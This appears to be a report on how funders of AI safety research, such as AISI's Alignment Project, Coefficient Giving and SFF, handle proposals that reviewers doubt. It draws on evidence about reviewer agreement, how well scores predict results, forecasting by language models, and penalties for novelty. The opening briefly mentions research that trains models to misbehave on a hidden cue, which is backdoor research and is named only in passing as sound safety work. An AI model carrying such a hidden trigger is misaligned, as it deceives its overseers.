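# How funders of AI safety research should treat proposals expert reviewers find implausible

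## Who funds AI safety research and what reviewers are asked to judge

AI safety research is meant to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Alignment research is the part meant to make those systems do what people intend. Some researchers train a language model to misbehave on a hidden cue and then test whether standard safety methods catch it. Others try to prove theorems about how training shapes a system's behaviour. AI companies employ many of the researchers, and most of the others depend on grants from foundations, governments and a few rich donors.

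Funders of AI safety research usually ask expert reviewers to judge proposals and advise the grantmaker, the person or body that decides which ones get money. In this report, a proposal is implausible if most of the experts consulted expect the project to fail, or to be useless even if it succeeds. Most implausible proposals probably deserve rejection, but experts have been wrong before, so the grantmaker has to decide how far to trust them.

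### From application to decision

The Alignment Project is an example of the usual route. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, launched it in July 2025 with other governments, charities and AI companies. It began with a call, a public notice describing the work a funder wants to pay for. AISI sought research on how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt, and how to design systems that do not attempt them. Grants would typically range from £50,000 to £1 million.

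AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* sets out what happens next. Applicants confirm that they belong to an eligible university, non-profit or company, and send an expression of interest. In at most 500 words they explain the problem, why it matters, how they would solve it and what is new about their approach. They get another 500 words for deliverables and 200 for the budget. After an eligibility check, assessors apply five criteria:

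- relevance: the project fits the programme's aims and addresses a well-defined problem;
- feasibility: the method is clear, and realistic for the time and money requested;
- innovation: the idea is original and goes beyond incremental improvement;
- actionability: the work will have tangible outputs and a path to use;
- team: the applicants have the expertise, track record and resources to deliver.

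The guidance includes no weights for the criteria, so an assessor who finds a project highly original but doubts its method must decide alone how much the originality offsets those doubts.

Shortlisted applicants then spend about four weeks with a Research Sponsor, an expert who helps them improve the plan, the budget and the theory of change (the chain of steps by which the results would reduce risk). Expert reviewers and a moderation board assess the full proposal, and the sponsors do not sit on the final panel. Each funder in the coalition may also score proposals by its own criteria before the final decisions.

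AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications, from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, a success rate of 7.5% at most. It rejected about seven in eight applications at the first stage, then funded about six in ten of those it shortlisted. About 700 of the roughly 740 rejections therefore came at the first stage, where applicants had 1,200 words to make their case. AISI set the timetable before it knew how many people would apply, and allowed one week between the deadline and the first-stage results. An unusual idea that needs a long argument is probably most at risk at this stage, before any panel discusses it.

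The programme started with £15 million and grew to £27 million as partners joined, including OpenAI, which contributed £5.6 million. The announcement of the 60 grants describes the £27 million as available, but the programme's home page, AISI's *The Alignment Project*, describes it as awarded. If AISI and its partners awarded all of it, the average grant was about £450,000. AISI had said that applications for a second round would open in summer 2026, but it later said on the home page that a similar programme was unlikely that year, so only the first round has results.

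### The other main funders

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, works on a much larger scale. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered roughly $40 million over five months for technical safety research and asked for only 300 words at the first stage. The foundation described its list of 21 research areas as biased toward topics its evaluators knew. One area was "new moonshots for aligning superintelligence", meaning entirely new ways to align systems far more capable than people. The foundation saw an important possibility that no current approach would be enough for such systems, but it still set a high bar for proposals in that area.

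Coefficient Giving's spending has since grown several times over. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, and the organisation expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. The largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment organisation under the researcher Geoffrey Irving. The approval procedure is very different from AISI's. A typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it, and a $10 million grant for an institute of mathematicians took 12 days from first conversation to approval. Funding can therefore depend heavily on how those two people treat an outside expert's doubts.

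The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) advises the investor Jaan Tallinn and sometimes other donors. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $34.33 million in recommendations from twelve evaluators, whose separate valuations SFF combines by computer. About 86% of the money went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. For 2026, SFF estimates a total of $20 million to $40 million, some of it for climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement. In an unusual first screening, trusted individuals hand out small advance grants, and an application normally needs one to enter the round.

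The Long-Term Future Fund was the best-known source of funding for small and early projects. According to EA Funds, which ran it, the fund made more than 820 grants from 2017 on, worth just under $35 million in total, or about $43,000 each. Its managers announced in August 2026 that they would close it. The outgoing lead wrote in *Closing the LTFF* that many of the most exciting grants had also created the most legal risk for the host charity, and that this had come to limit which projects the lead would consider. Unusual proposals can therefore go unfunded for reasons that no reviewer raised. Up to three-quarters of the remaining money will go mainly through Lightcone Commons, a new joint round that expects to give out $15 million to $25 million. The rest will go to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which starts with about $1 million and plans grants that are typically below $150,000.

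Other sources include Schmidt Sciences, a foundation whose *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)* offers grants in two tiers, one of up to $1 million and one of $1 million to $5 million or more. More money may be coming. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy of all kinds if Anthropic and OpenAI list on the stock market. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) mentions that Anthropic has since listed. Chen also suspects that existing donors such as Tallinn are heavily invested in AI, in which case a crash would shrink several of these budgets at once.

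### Four meanings of "implausible"

A reviewer who calls a proposal implausible may mean that the method will not work, that it could work but would not reduce the risk, or that the plan is sound but this team cannot carry it out. Reviewers also sometimes call a proposal implausible because they cannot follow the argument.

One of the 60 projects funded by the Alignment Project is a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers during training, being developed by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford. With today's optimisers, it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions training will reach. The new one should follow a known probability distribution, which might let developers steer training toward safer results. Four sceptical reviewers might give this proposal the same low score for different reasons. The first doubts that the optimiser will perform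 well on large models. The second accepts that it will, but sees no reason why predictable training should produce safer models. The third wonders whether a university group has the engineers for a test at that scale, and the fourth cannot follow the mathematics. The researchers plan to test the optimiser at "meaningful scale" and examine whether predictability brings practical control. These experiments bear on the first two doubts, but they will not help the reviewer who cannot follow the mathematics.

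AISI's criteria cover three of these objections. Reviewers can record doubts about the method under feasibility, doubts about the effect on risk under relevance and actionability, and doubts about the people under the team criterion. No criterion covers a reviewer's failure to understand the proposal. A reviewer who doesn't understand it will most likely mark down feasibility, and the grantmaker will then read the low mark as a judgment of the project, when it reflects the proposal's writing or the reviewer's background.

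A single score also hides how the first three doubts combine. The chance that a project proves useful is the chance that the method can work, times the chance that the team delivers if the method can work, times the chance that the result reduces risk if the team delivers. Suppose a reviewer puts these at 10%, 90% and 90%. The product is about 8%, as it would be for 90%, 90% and 10%, or for 45%, 45% and 40%. In the first case, a cheap early test of the method could resolve most of the reviewer's doubt. In the second, the grantmaker would learn almost nothing from the same test, because the reviewer already expects the method to work and doubts that the result would reduce risk.

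Some funders ask for part of this breakdown. In a call worth $8 million to $10 million, Coefficient Giving judges a project's likelihood of success separately from its potential impact, though the team's expertise still counts toward the likelihood of success. *What's wrong with grantmaking*, an essay from July 2026, argues for going further by letting some people design projects and others apply to lead them. At present, an applicant must identify what the field lacks, design a project to fill the gap and volunteer to run it, and the grantmaker must judge all of this at once. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, already pays $10,000 for each proposal it publishes, whether or not the author wants to do the work. Separating the two roles would keep reviewers from rejecting a good idea because the applicant is weak. It would help less when reviewers find the idea itself wrong or incomprehensible.

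### Wasted grants and wrongful rejections

A grantmaker can fund a project that turns out not to be worth its cost (a wasted grant) or turn down a proposal that would have been worth its cost (a wrongful rejection). Both terms describe outcomes, so a wasted grant was not necessarily a bad decision. A one-in-ten chance of a very large gain can be well worth funding, even though such grants will fail nine times in ten. EA Funds tells donors to the Transformative AI Fund that most grants will return little or nothing and that an occasional large success has to make up for the rest.

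A funder can learn which of its grants were wasted, but not which rejected projects would have been worth funding. AISI pays grantees monthly in arrears, against milestone reports, and its staff check a final report against the agreed outcomes. Rejected applicants send no reports, and many of their projects never happen unless somebody else pays for them. If 5% of the roughly 740 applications AISI rejected had been worth funding, it would have missed 37 good projects, more than half the number it funded. But its records would look the same if the share were zero or 15%.

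This gives grantmakers a motive for caution, since donors or ministers can ask awkward questions about a project that failed but won't ask about a good one that was turned down. It also makes bad screening rules hard to notice, because a rule that rejects good but odd ideas will appear to work well as long as the projects it lets through do fine. Publishing near misses helps a little. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists recommendations beyond those Tallinn chose to fund, so other donors can take them up and anyone can later check how they fared. However, evaluators liked these proposals, so their results provide little evidence about the ones evaluators thought hopeless.

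### Why this field is hard to review

Funders of medicine or physics make both errors too, but AI safety has fewer people who can judge a proposal. *Grantmaking for AI safety*, by 80,000 Hours, argues that there are too few grantmakers because the job combines expertise, an eye for talent and strategic judgement. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its impact. But in *Closing the LTFF*, the Long-Term Future Fund's outgoing lead thinks hours of evaluation matter less than the field's ability to notice important considerations it has underrated, and that full-time grantmaking is a poor way to develop that ability. If so, hiring more reviewers with the same outlook would speed up decisions without making wrongful rejections rarer.

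The field also lacks an agreed measure of success. Much alignment research aims to prevent harm from systems that do not exist yet, so researchers cannot measure its effect the way they measure a vaccine's, by counting infections. Papers and citations are poor evidence that the danger has shrunk. Open Philanthropy noted in its 2025 call that fundamental research in any field often takes many years, even decades, to yield usable techniques. Grantmakers may therefore not know for a long time whether a project was useful or the grant was wasted.

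AISI warns that methods that work on today's models may fail on later ones, so a reviewer has to guess what AI will look like when the project ends. The head of Coefficient Giving's AI grantmaking now expects transformative AI sooner than before, and one of Coefficient's teams plans specifically for transformative AI arriving within a few years. Two reviewers might agree on every technical point in a ten-year theory programme and still disagree about funding it, because one of them expects dangerous systems in three years.

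Finally, some safety projects could do harm. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), an AI company's offer of up to $50,000 in computing credits, gives the example of computer security, where the skills that let a model find and patch weaknesses can also speed up attacks. When an ordinary project fails, the funder loses the grant. If a project like this succeeds, it can do far greater harm to other people. A reviewer may therefore score it low while fully expecting it to work, and a grantmaker looking for undervalued long shots should not take the low score as a sign that the reviewer finds the project implausible.

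## How well review scores predict results

When a proposal ranks near the bottom of the list, a grantmaker needs to know whether other reviewers would have ranked it there and whether proposals with low scores turn out badly. These are separate questions, because reviewers can agree closely and all be wrong. There is plenty of evidence on how much reviewers agree, but much less on how well their scores predict results.

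### Do reviewers agree?

Researchers usually measure agreement between reviewers with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the proposals. The rest comes from factors such as reviewers' tastes, how harshly they score and the day they read the proposal. The correlation is 1 when all reviewers give each proposal the same score, and 0 when scores are unrelated to which proposal was read. Researchers commonly consider 0.75 good. When a funder averages several reviewers' scores, the reviewers' quirks partly cancel out, so the average is more consistent than any one score.

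The UK Metascience Unit, in *A year in metascience (2025)*, reports how much more consistent. The unit, a government team that experiments with ways of funding research, ran a trial in which applicants reviewed each other's proposals. The intraclass correlation rose from 0.4 with three reviewers to 0.7 with nine. That is close to what a standard result, the Spearman-Brown formula, predicts:

r_k = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

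The Spearman-Brown formula, r_k = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), gives the reliability of the average score from k reviewers, where r is the reliability of one reviewer's scores. If the average of three reviewers has a reliability of 0.4, then r is about 0.18, which means less than a fifth of the variation in one reviewer's scores comes from differences between proposals. The average of nine reviewers would have a reliability of about 0.67. A funder would need 14 reviewers per proposal to reach 0.75, and few AI safety funders could find that many.

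Other studies have mostly found single reviewers only a little more consistent than this. Cole, Cole and Simon (1981) had new reviewers score 150 proposals in chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics. The US National Science Foundation had already funded half of them and rejected the rest. *The Reliability of Peer Review for Manuscript and Grant Submissions* (Cicchetti, 1993) puts the agreement between the foundation's own reviewers at 0.25 to 0.37, depending on the field, and between the new reviewers at 0.32 to 0.36 when they knew who the applicants were. Pier and colleagues (2018) had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and found no agreement. Most of those applications were strong, though, and differences in quality are smaller and harder to detect when all the proposals are good.

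The largest recent study, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found average correlations of 0.50 to 0.65. Consistently harsh or lenient reviewers accounted for only 3.1% of the disagreement, so a funder gains little by adjusting for severity. Features of the application accounted for 24.1%, and more than half had no identified source. Reviewers chosen for their knowledge of the subject disagreed slightly more than general panel members did, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. This fits Cole's view, in *Consensus and the reliability of peer-review evaluations*, that reviewers disagree mainly because every science lacks consensus at its frontier, not because they are biased. If Cole is right, a grantmaker should expect good specialists to disagree about an AI safety proposal.

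Machine learning has its own evidence from finished papers, which ought to be easier to judge than plans. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2021 experiment at NeurIPS, a leading conference. The organisers sent a random tenth of submissions to two separate committees, without telling either one. The committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%. Two committees accepting papers at random, at the same rate, would have disagreed on 35.1%. A smaller experiment in 2014 gave a similar result. *The Review Lottery* (2026) estimates review noise at another machine-learning conference without duplicating any papers, and its simulation of three-person committees matches the 2021 disagreement rate.

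When two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers, one rejected 50.6% of the papers the other accepted, and accepted only 14.9% of those the other rejected. Rejections look much more dependable than acceptances largely because the committees rejected most papers. If the second committee had picked the same number of papers at random, it would still have accepted only about 23% of the papers the first rejected.

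The committees also agreed less at lower acceptance rates. If the conference had accepted only the papers recommended for a talk or other special billing, about 3% of the total, each committee would have rejected 88.8% of the other's choices. At an acceptance rate of 16%, each would have rejected 63.2%. AISI funded at most 7.5% of applicants to the Alignment Project. If its panels behaved like these committees, a second set of panels would probably have replaced more than half of the 60 funded projects.

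Reviewers find it easier to agree that a proposal falls short than that it deserves funding. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding in 81–82% of cases for the weaker applications and only 33–35% for the best. But their scores for the weaker applications were further apart. Two reviewers may both score a proposal too low to fund while one thinks it nearly good enough and the other thinks it hopeless.

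Low agreement among reviewers also limits how well their scores can predict results. In the standard theory of test scores, the correlation between a score and any outcome cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability. For one reviewer, with a reliability of 0.18, the maximum correlation is about 0.43. For nine reviewers, with a reliability of 0.67, it is about 0.82. How close real scores come to the maximum depends on how good the reviewers' shared judgment is, which can only be measured by comparing scores with results.

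### Do scores predict results?

The largest test of whether review scores predict results followed 137,215 grants awarded between 1980 and 2008 by the NIH, the world's biggest funder of medical research (Li and Agha 2015, included in Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?*). NIH panels rank applications by percentile, and lower numbers are better. Even among applicants with similar records and institutions, grants that scored about ten points worse (one standard deviation) produced 7% fewer publications, 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer patents. The reviewers had evidently noticed something about the proposals that the applicants' CVs did not show.

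*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalysed the 102,740 grants with percentile scores of 20 or better, since the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Within that group, scores explained about 1% of the variation in citations. A grant picked at random from the more-cited half would have a better score than one from the less-cited half about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Grants with scores of 2 or better were cited noticeably more, but 17% of those with a perfect score produced no citations.

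These two papers describe nearly the same relationship, though they are often contrasted. Before Li and Agha adjusted for applicants' records, a ten-point worse score went with 18.6% fewer citations, or about 54 fewer for a grant with the average of 291. The standard deviation between grants was 574, more than ten times that difference. This implies a correlation of roughly 0.09, which is also what Fang and colleagues found. An agency that makes thousands of awards gains something by following such scores, but a grantmaker deciding on one proposal learns very little from a ten-point difference.

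These findings all concern funded proposals. Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, explain why such data cannot show how the rejected ones would have done. They looked at 39,337 applications from 2007 and 2008. The NIH funded 17.4% of them, and 97% of the funded ones had scores in the best 30 percentiles. A test looks weaker than it is when researchers can follow up only those who passed. For example, trainee pilots' scores on a screening test had a correlation of 0.64 with completing the training. Among the top 13% of applicants, the correlation was only 0.18, because their scores were too alike for the test to separate them. The weak relationship between scores and results among funded grants therefore doesn't show whether reviewers are good or bad at spotting hopeless proposals.

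The few badly scored proposals that the NIH funded don't show how well such proposals would do in general. Only 36 of the 6,830 awards that Lindner and Nakamura examined had scores worse than 40. Officials had picked these from many others with similar scores and often negotiated changes before funding them, so the scores often applied to plans that were later revised. Li and Agha found that among grants scored worse than 50, about 1% of their sample, worse scores went with more citations. They attribute this to officials choosing well when they made rare exceptions. That is encouraging for a grantmaker who overrules reviewers after a close look, but it is not evidence that the other low-scoring proposals were good.

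Li and Agha thought it unlikely that the NIH was systematically rejecting high-potential work, because funded grants with better scores tended to produce more influential research. This assumes the trend continues among worse scores, for which they had almost no data. To test it properly, a funder would have to award grants at random across the whole range of scores, and researchers would have to carry out the projects as proposed. According to Lindner and Nakamura, nobody had done this by 2015.

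Lindner and Nakamura also argue that citations are a doubtful sign of good research even in medicine. The NIH results are best taken as a reason not to put much weight on small differences between good scores.

### Forecasting AI research

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave 25 specialists in natural language processing descriptions of two methods with the same goal and asked which had done better on a set of standard tests. Five specialists judged each of five topics, one of which was alignment. The majority of the five picked the better method in 48.9% of 45 pairs, no better than chance. Taking only the best specialist in each topic raised accuracy to 60.0%, but the researchers chose those specialists by their results on the same pairs, which inflates the figure. A language model trained on 6,000 earlier comparisons and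 able to look up papers scored 64.4%.

Individual experts agreed with their group's majority 75.1% of the time, compared with the 69% expected if five people each tossed a coin. The experts shared a few opinions, but these did not help them predict results. According to Wen and colleagues, people were often convinced by mathematically complex methods that did not work.

With only 45 pairs, the majority's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 63%. The experts spent just nine minutes on each pair, and they had to choose between two methods that someone had thought worth testing. Reviewers of a grant proposal usually have more information, and telling a hopeless project from a decent one may be easier. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that a specialist's quick impression of an AI method is reliable.

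Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, compared expert scores for research ideas before and after the ideas were carried out. Experts first scored ideas from people and from a language model. The team then randomly assigned 43 of these ideas to researchers, who spent about 100 hours each carrying them out, and other experts reviewed the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from. The average score fell from 5.4 out of 10 to 3.4 for the model's ideas, and from 4.6 to 4.0 for the human ideas. Reviewers had preferred the model's ideas before the work and slightly preferred the human ones after it, although the difference after the work could be chance.

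More important for a grantmaker, the early scores barely predicted the later ones. The correlation between overall scores was 0.16 for the human ideas and −0.09 for the model's. Expected effectiveness, the score closest to a forecast of whether a method would work, had a correlation with measured effectiveness of 0.02 for the human ideas and 0.17 for the model's. These estimates are imprecise. With 19 human ideas, the true correlation for their overall scores could be as high as 0.57. The ideas were also all about ways of prompting language models, and six of them concerned safety. But the reviewers' comments suggest why the scores predicted so little. Many reviewers had assumed the experiments would succeed, so they were judging how interesting a success would be.

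By 2026, models compared even more favourably with experts. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) compiled 11,488 pairs of ideas from public rankings. A small model they trained on most of the pairs picked the winner in 77.1% of the test pairs, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without such training.

More recent general-purpose models do well without special training. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five of them forecast the effect of changes to machine-learning programs. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right for 82% of the changes, and its forecasts explained 49% of the variation in results. The paper also reports that every model underestimated large effects, but its figures don't show that forecasters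 fail to spot big improvements. An unbiased forecaster who can explain 49% of the variation will, on average, predict 49% of each actual change, because the rest is unpredictable. Opus 5.5 predicted 61%, so its forecasts were slightly too large. Reviewers' forecasts will likewise be too low for the few projects that succeed spectacularly, even if the reviewers judged as well as anyone could.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared models with 24 human experts at choosing which experiments to run. A separate AI agent wrote all the code, so only the choices differed. On average over the tasks, Opus 5.5 needed less than half the computing time of the best expert to reach the same result. Two other findings limit what this means for unusual proposals. Two earlier models were about half as efficient when they could not see the scoring method, though with four tasks this could be chance.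 None of the 540 model solutions that the researchers classified contained a component new to the literature. A grantmaker could reasonably ask a current model for a forecast when a project has a quick, measurable result, but neither models nor people have a comparable record on theory programmes about systems that do not exist yet.

Experts may still be able to tell which outcomes are predictable. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) posed 405 questions about the results of recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Experts got about 20% right overall, but their accuracy ranged from about 5% on the questions they considered least predictable without running the experiment to about 80% on those they considered most predictable. The AI models in the study, now at least a generation old, showed no such pattern. Funders could easily ask reviewers how predictable they think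 a project's outcome is, along with what they expect. A flat "will not work" deserves much more weight when the reviewer thinks the outcome is predictable.

### How far one "will not work" should move a grantmaker

Suppose a grantmaker believes that 10% of proposals of a certain kind would succeed, and a reviewer says one of them will not work. Assume the reviewer is 70% accurate, saying "will not work" about 70% of the projects that would fail and 30% of those that would succeed. This is a generous assumption for AI research, given how Wen's experts did.

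Out of 1,000 such proposals, 100 would succeed and 900 would fail. The reviewer turns down 30 of the 100 and 630 of the 900, or 660 in all. A rejected proposal therefore has a 30 in 660 chance of success, about 4.5%, which is slightly less than half the 10% chance for all 1,000.

Suppose a second reviewer, also 70% accurate, judges the 30 good and 630 bad projects that the first turned down. If the two make their mistakes independently, the second turns down 9 of the good projects and 441 of the bad ones, so a project both reject has a 9 in 450, or 2%, chance of success. But suppose the two trained in the same place and learned to distrust the same methods, so that the second repeats the first's verdict in four cases out of five and judges independently in the fifth. The second then turns down about 26 of the good projects and 592 of the bad ones, and the chance of success is 4.2%, barely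 below the 4.5% after one review.

The same calculation for other levels of accuracy, always starting from 10%, gives these chances of success:

| Reviewer's accuracy | After one "will not work" | After two, independent | After two, mostly shared judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 60% | 6.9% | 4.7% | 6.6% |
| 70% | 4.5% | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| 80% | 2.7% | 0.7% | 2.4% |
| 90% | 1.2% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

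The intraclass correlation cannot be used to tell which of the last two columns applies, because it counts a shared mistake as agreement. A panel of people with the same blind spot will look consistent. A funder that adds reviewers to raise the correlation should therefore look for people with different training, even though they may well agree less.

A reviewer's overall accuracy can also mislead. Someone who says "will not work" about every proposal in this example will be right 90% of the time but give the grantmaker no information. To learn whether a reviewer's doubts help predict results, the grantmaker needs to know how often that reviewer also doubts projects that succeed.

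The grantmaker may have arrived at the 10% estimate by noting that most people in the field distrust this kind of work. If so, a reviewer from the same field who repeats that distrust adds no new evidence, and the estimate should hardly move.

Whether a fall from 10% to 4.5% should change the decision depends on what success would be worth. At 10%, a grant of £450,000, roughly the Alignment Project's average, breaks even if success is worth £4.5 million. After one "will not work" from the 70% reviewer, success has to be worth about £10 million. A second "will not work" raises that to nearly £11 million if the second reviewer thinks like the first, and to more than £22 million if the two are independent.

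## Whether novelty lowered the score

A reviewer's judgment that a proposal will not work should count for less if it is partly a reaction to the proposal's novelty, meaning how far it departs from existing work. Novel projects may well fail more often, and if so they deserve somewhat lower scores. The concern is a novelty penalty, where novelty lowers a proposal's score by more than its true prospects justify. Researchers in several countries have found lower scores for highly novel proposals or lower success rates for applicants with novel track records. Showing that the scores were too low is much harder, because nobody knows how the rejected projects would have turned out.

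### An experiment inside a grant round

The best-known evidence comes from *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016). For this study, the researchers redesigned the first phase of a real grant round at a US medical school. The school asked for ideas about diseases of the endocrine (hormone) system and received 150 proposals, averaging about six pages. The best 12 won $2,500 each, and a second phase offered $1 million in research grants. The team recruited 142 of the university's researchers as evaluators, only some of whom worked on these diseases. Each scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10 for likely impact, giving 2,130 evaluations in all. Evaluators did not know who had written the proposals or who else was scoring them.

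A trained librarian labelled each proposal with about 12 terms from the standard index of medical research. The team measured intellectual distance by how little these terms overlapped with the terms attached to an evaluator's own papers. They measured novelty as the share of all possible pairs of a proposal's terms that had never appeared together in any of about 21 million published articles. The team converted both measures to percentiles.

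Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own work. Scores rose by 1.1 points from the closest pairings to the most distant, or by 0.9 points after adjusting for each evaluator's general severity. Proposals were assigned to evaluators at random, so differences in proposal quality cannot explain this. Boudreau and colleagues think specialists see more of a proposal's problems. However, 1.1 points is the difference between the two extremes. The closest evaluator for each proposal was on average at the 13th percentile of distance and the whole group at the 50th, so the typical gap between the nearest expert and the average evaluator would be only about 0.4 points.

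It is less clear that the closest experts were also better judges. Ranking the proposals by the closest expert's score alone moved them by 32 places on average. Two unrelated rankings of 150 proposals would differ by about 50 places, and any single reviewer's ranking contains a lot of chance, so much of the 32 is probably noise. The team found that removing evaluators' personal quirks moved the experts' ranking of the stronger proposals further from the group's, which suggests the experts were seeing something the others missed. But the study has no project results to show whether they were right.

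In a small field like AI safety, being close to a reviewer's own work may also help a proposal. Li (2015), whose work Boudreau and colleagues discuss, found that NIH applicants were more likely to win a grant if members of the review committee had cited their work. Those committees knew the applicants' names and discussed the proposals together, as AI safety reviewers often do.

Novelty had a larger estimated effect than distance. After adjustments, scores fell by 2.7 points from the least to the most novel proposals. Most of this drop occurred in the most novel fifth. Among the less novel proposals, scores rose with novelty, presumably because evaluators expect research to contain something new.

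The team could randomise which evaluators scored a proposal but not how novel it was, so they adjusted for topic, length, number of references and figures, and the applicant's publications and citations. They had this information for only 689 of the 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs, probably about 50 proposals, since each had about 14 evaluators. Without adjustments, the drop in score was 0.25 points, which is small enough that it could be due to chance.

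Adding more adjustments generally made the estimate more negative. Boudreau and colleagues find this reassuring because they would expect hidden differences in quality to have the opposite effect. But the estimate grew tenfold, so it depends heavily on the choice of adjustments, and 50 proposals is a small sample for so many of them. The researchers also say they could not rule out that very novel proposals truly had worse prospects.

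*The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2012), an earlier version of the paper, found that a proposal one standard deviation more novel than another ranked about seven places lower out of 150. Doubts about feasibility could account for less than half of the drop, so the evaluators were not just predicting that novel projects would be hard to carry out.

The 2012 version also describes the penalty as uniform, but in the published version it falls mainly on the most novel proposals. A policy brief on the Research Council of Norway's website quotes the older wording but cites the published paper. A funder who relied on the brief would think that even modest novelty lowers an applicant's score.

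Two less-noticed findings matter for choosing reviewers. The closest experts were not detectably harsher on novel proposals than on others. Adding reviewers with more distant expertise would therefore raise the scores of novel and conventional proposals alike, leaving the novel ones ranked about where they were. Evaluators also disagreed no more about novel proposals than about the rest, although *Choose Your Moments* (Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, 2023) states that novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high ratings.

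### When reviewers see each other's scores

Panels usually compare scores before deciding, and this can lower the scores. In *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021), 369 evaluators from seven universities scored 97 medical research proposals in two real competitions. The first was for computational approaches to health problems and the second was on the microbes that live in the human body. After the evaluators scored a proposal, the researchers showed most of them an invented range of scores, supposedly from other reviewers, and let them change their own. In the second competition, for example, the range was 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9, regardless of the proposal.

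Compared with evaluators who saw scores similar to their own, those who saw lower scores cut theirs by 0.76 points on average, and those who saw higher scores raised theirs by 0.45. The scales ran to 8 in one competition and 9 in the other. In the second competition, where evaluators also explained their decisions, those who had seen lower scores mostly wrote about the proposal itself, often adding weaknesses they had not mentioned before. Those who had seen similar or higher scores more often wrote that they trusted their own judgment or agreed with the others.

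The difference is less certain than these averages suggest. Evaluators who gave a very high score could hardly be shown a higher one, so the fairest comparison is among those who gave middling scores and could be shown either higher or lower ones. These evaluators cut their scores by 0.63 points after seeing lower scores and raised them by 0.56 after seeing higher ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference was larger again, 0.91 against 0.51, when Lane and colleagues compared different reviews by the same evaluator.

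A proposal that divides its reviewers also loses only a little when they see each other's scores. Suppose two reviewers give it 8 and 3, then revise by the overall averages, so the higher score falls by 0.76 and the lower rises by 0.45. The proposal's average drops from 5.5 to about 5.35, which puts it below a rival with two scores of 5.5. This will change the outcome only for proposals near the funding line, the score below which proposals get no money.

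The evaluators in these experiments saw other evaluators' scores but not their reasons. In a live meeting the pull could be stronger, because reviewers hear reasons and know who is giving them, or weaker, because an enthusiast can answer the objections. Lane and colleagues did not measure how risky the projects were. They infer that sharing scores favours conservative projects because they assume that risky proposals have more visible weaknesses. That is plausible, but a proposal can also get a very low score because it is conventional and badly designed.

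The experiments also give a reason to be cautious when a panel's scores converge. In 160 reviews, the invented range happened to include the actual average of the other reviewers' scores for the proposal. Evaluators lowered their scores in 25% of these cases and raised them in 9%. The spread of scores shrank in both competitions, although the evaluators had received no new information about the science. A grantmaker who sees only the final scores could mistake this convergence for independent agreement among experts.

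### Decisions by real funders

The Swiss National Science Foundation set up its Sinergia programme to pay for breakthrough research by teams from different specialities. Ayoubi, Pezzoni and Visentin (2021), in *Does It Pay to Do Novel Science?*, studied all 255 applications from 2008 to 2012. They called a scientist novel if, in the previous three years, that person had published a paper citing two journals that no earlier paper in the study's data had cited together. At least 20 later papers also had to cite the same pair.

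Applications led by a novel scientist scored 0.70 points lower on a six-point scale, after adjustment for the team's record, discipline and budget. Their chance of funding was 31 percentage points lower. Judging by the unadjusted figures, about 10 of 35 such applications won grants (29%), compared with 104 of the other 220 (47%). With only 35 applications, a few different decisions would have changed the result noticeably, and the result weakened when Ayoubi and colleagues used a stricter definition of novelty. Having a few novel scientists on a team did not detectably lower its score, but scores dropped clearly when they made up more than two-thirds of the team.

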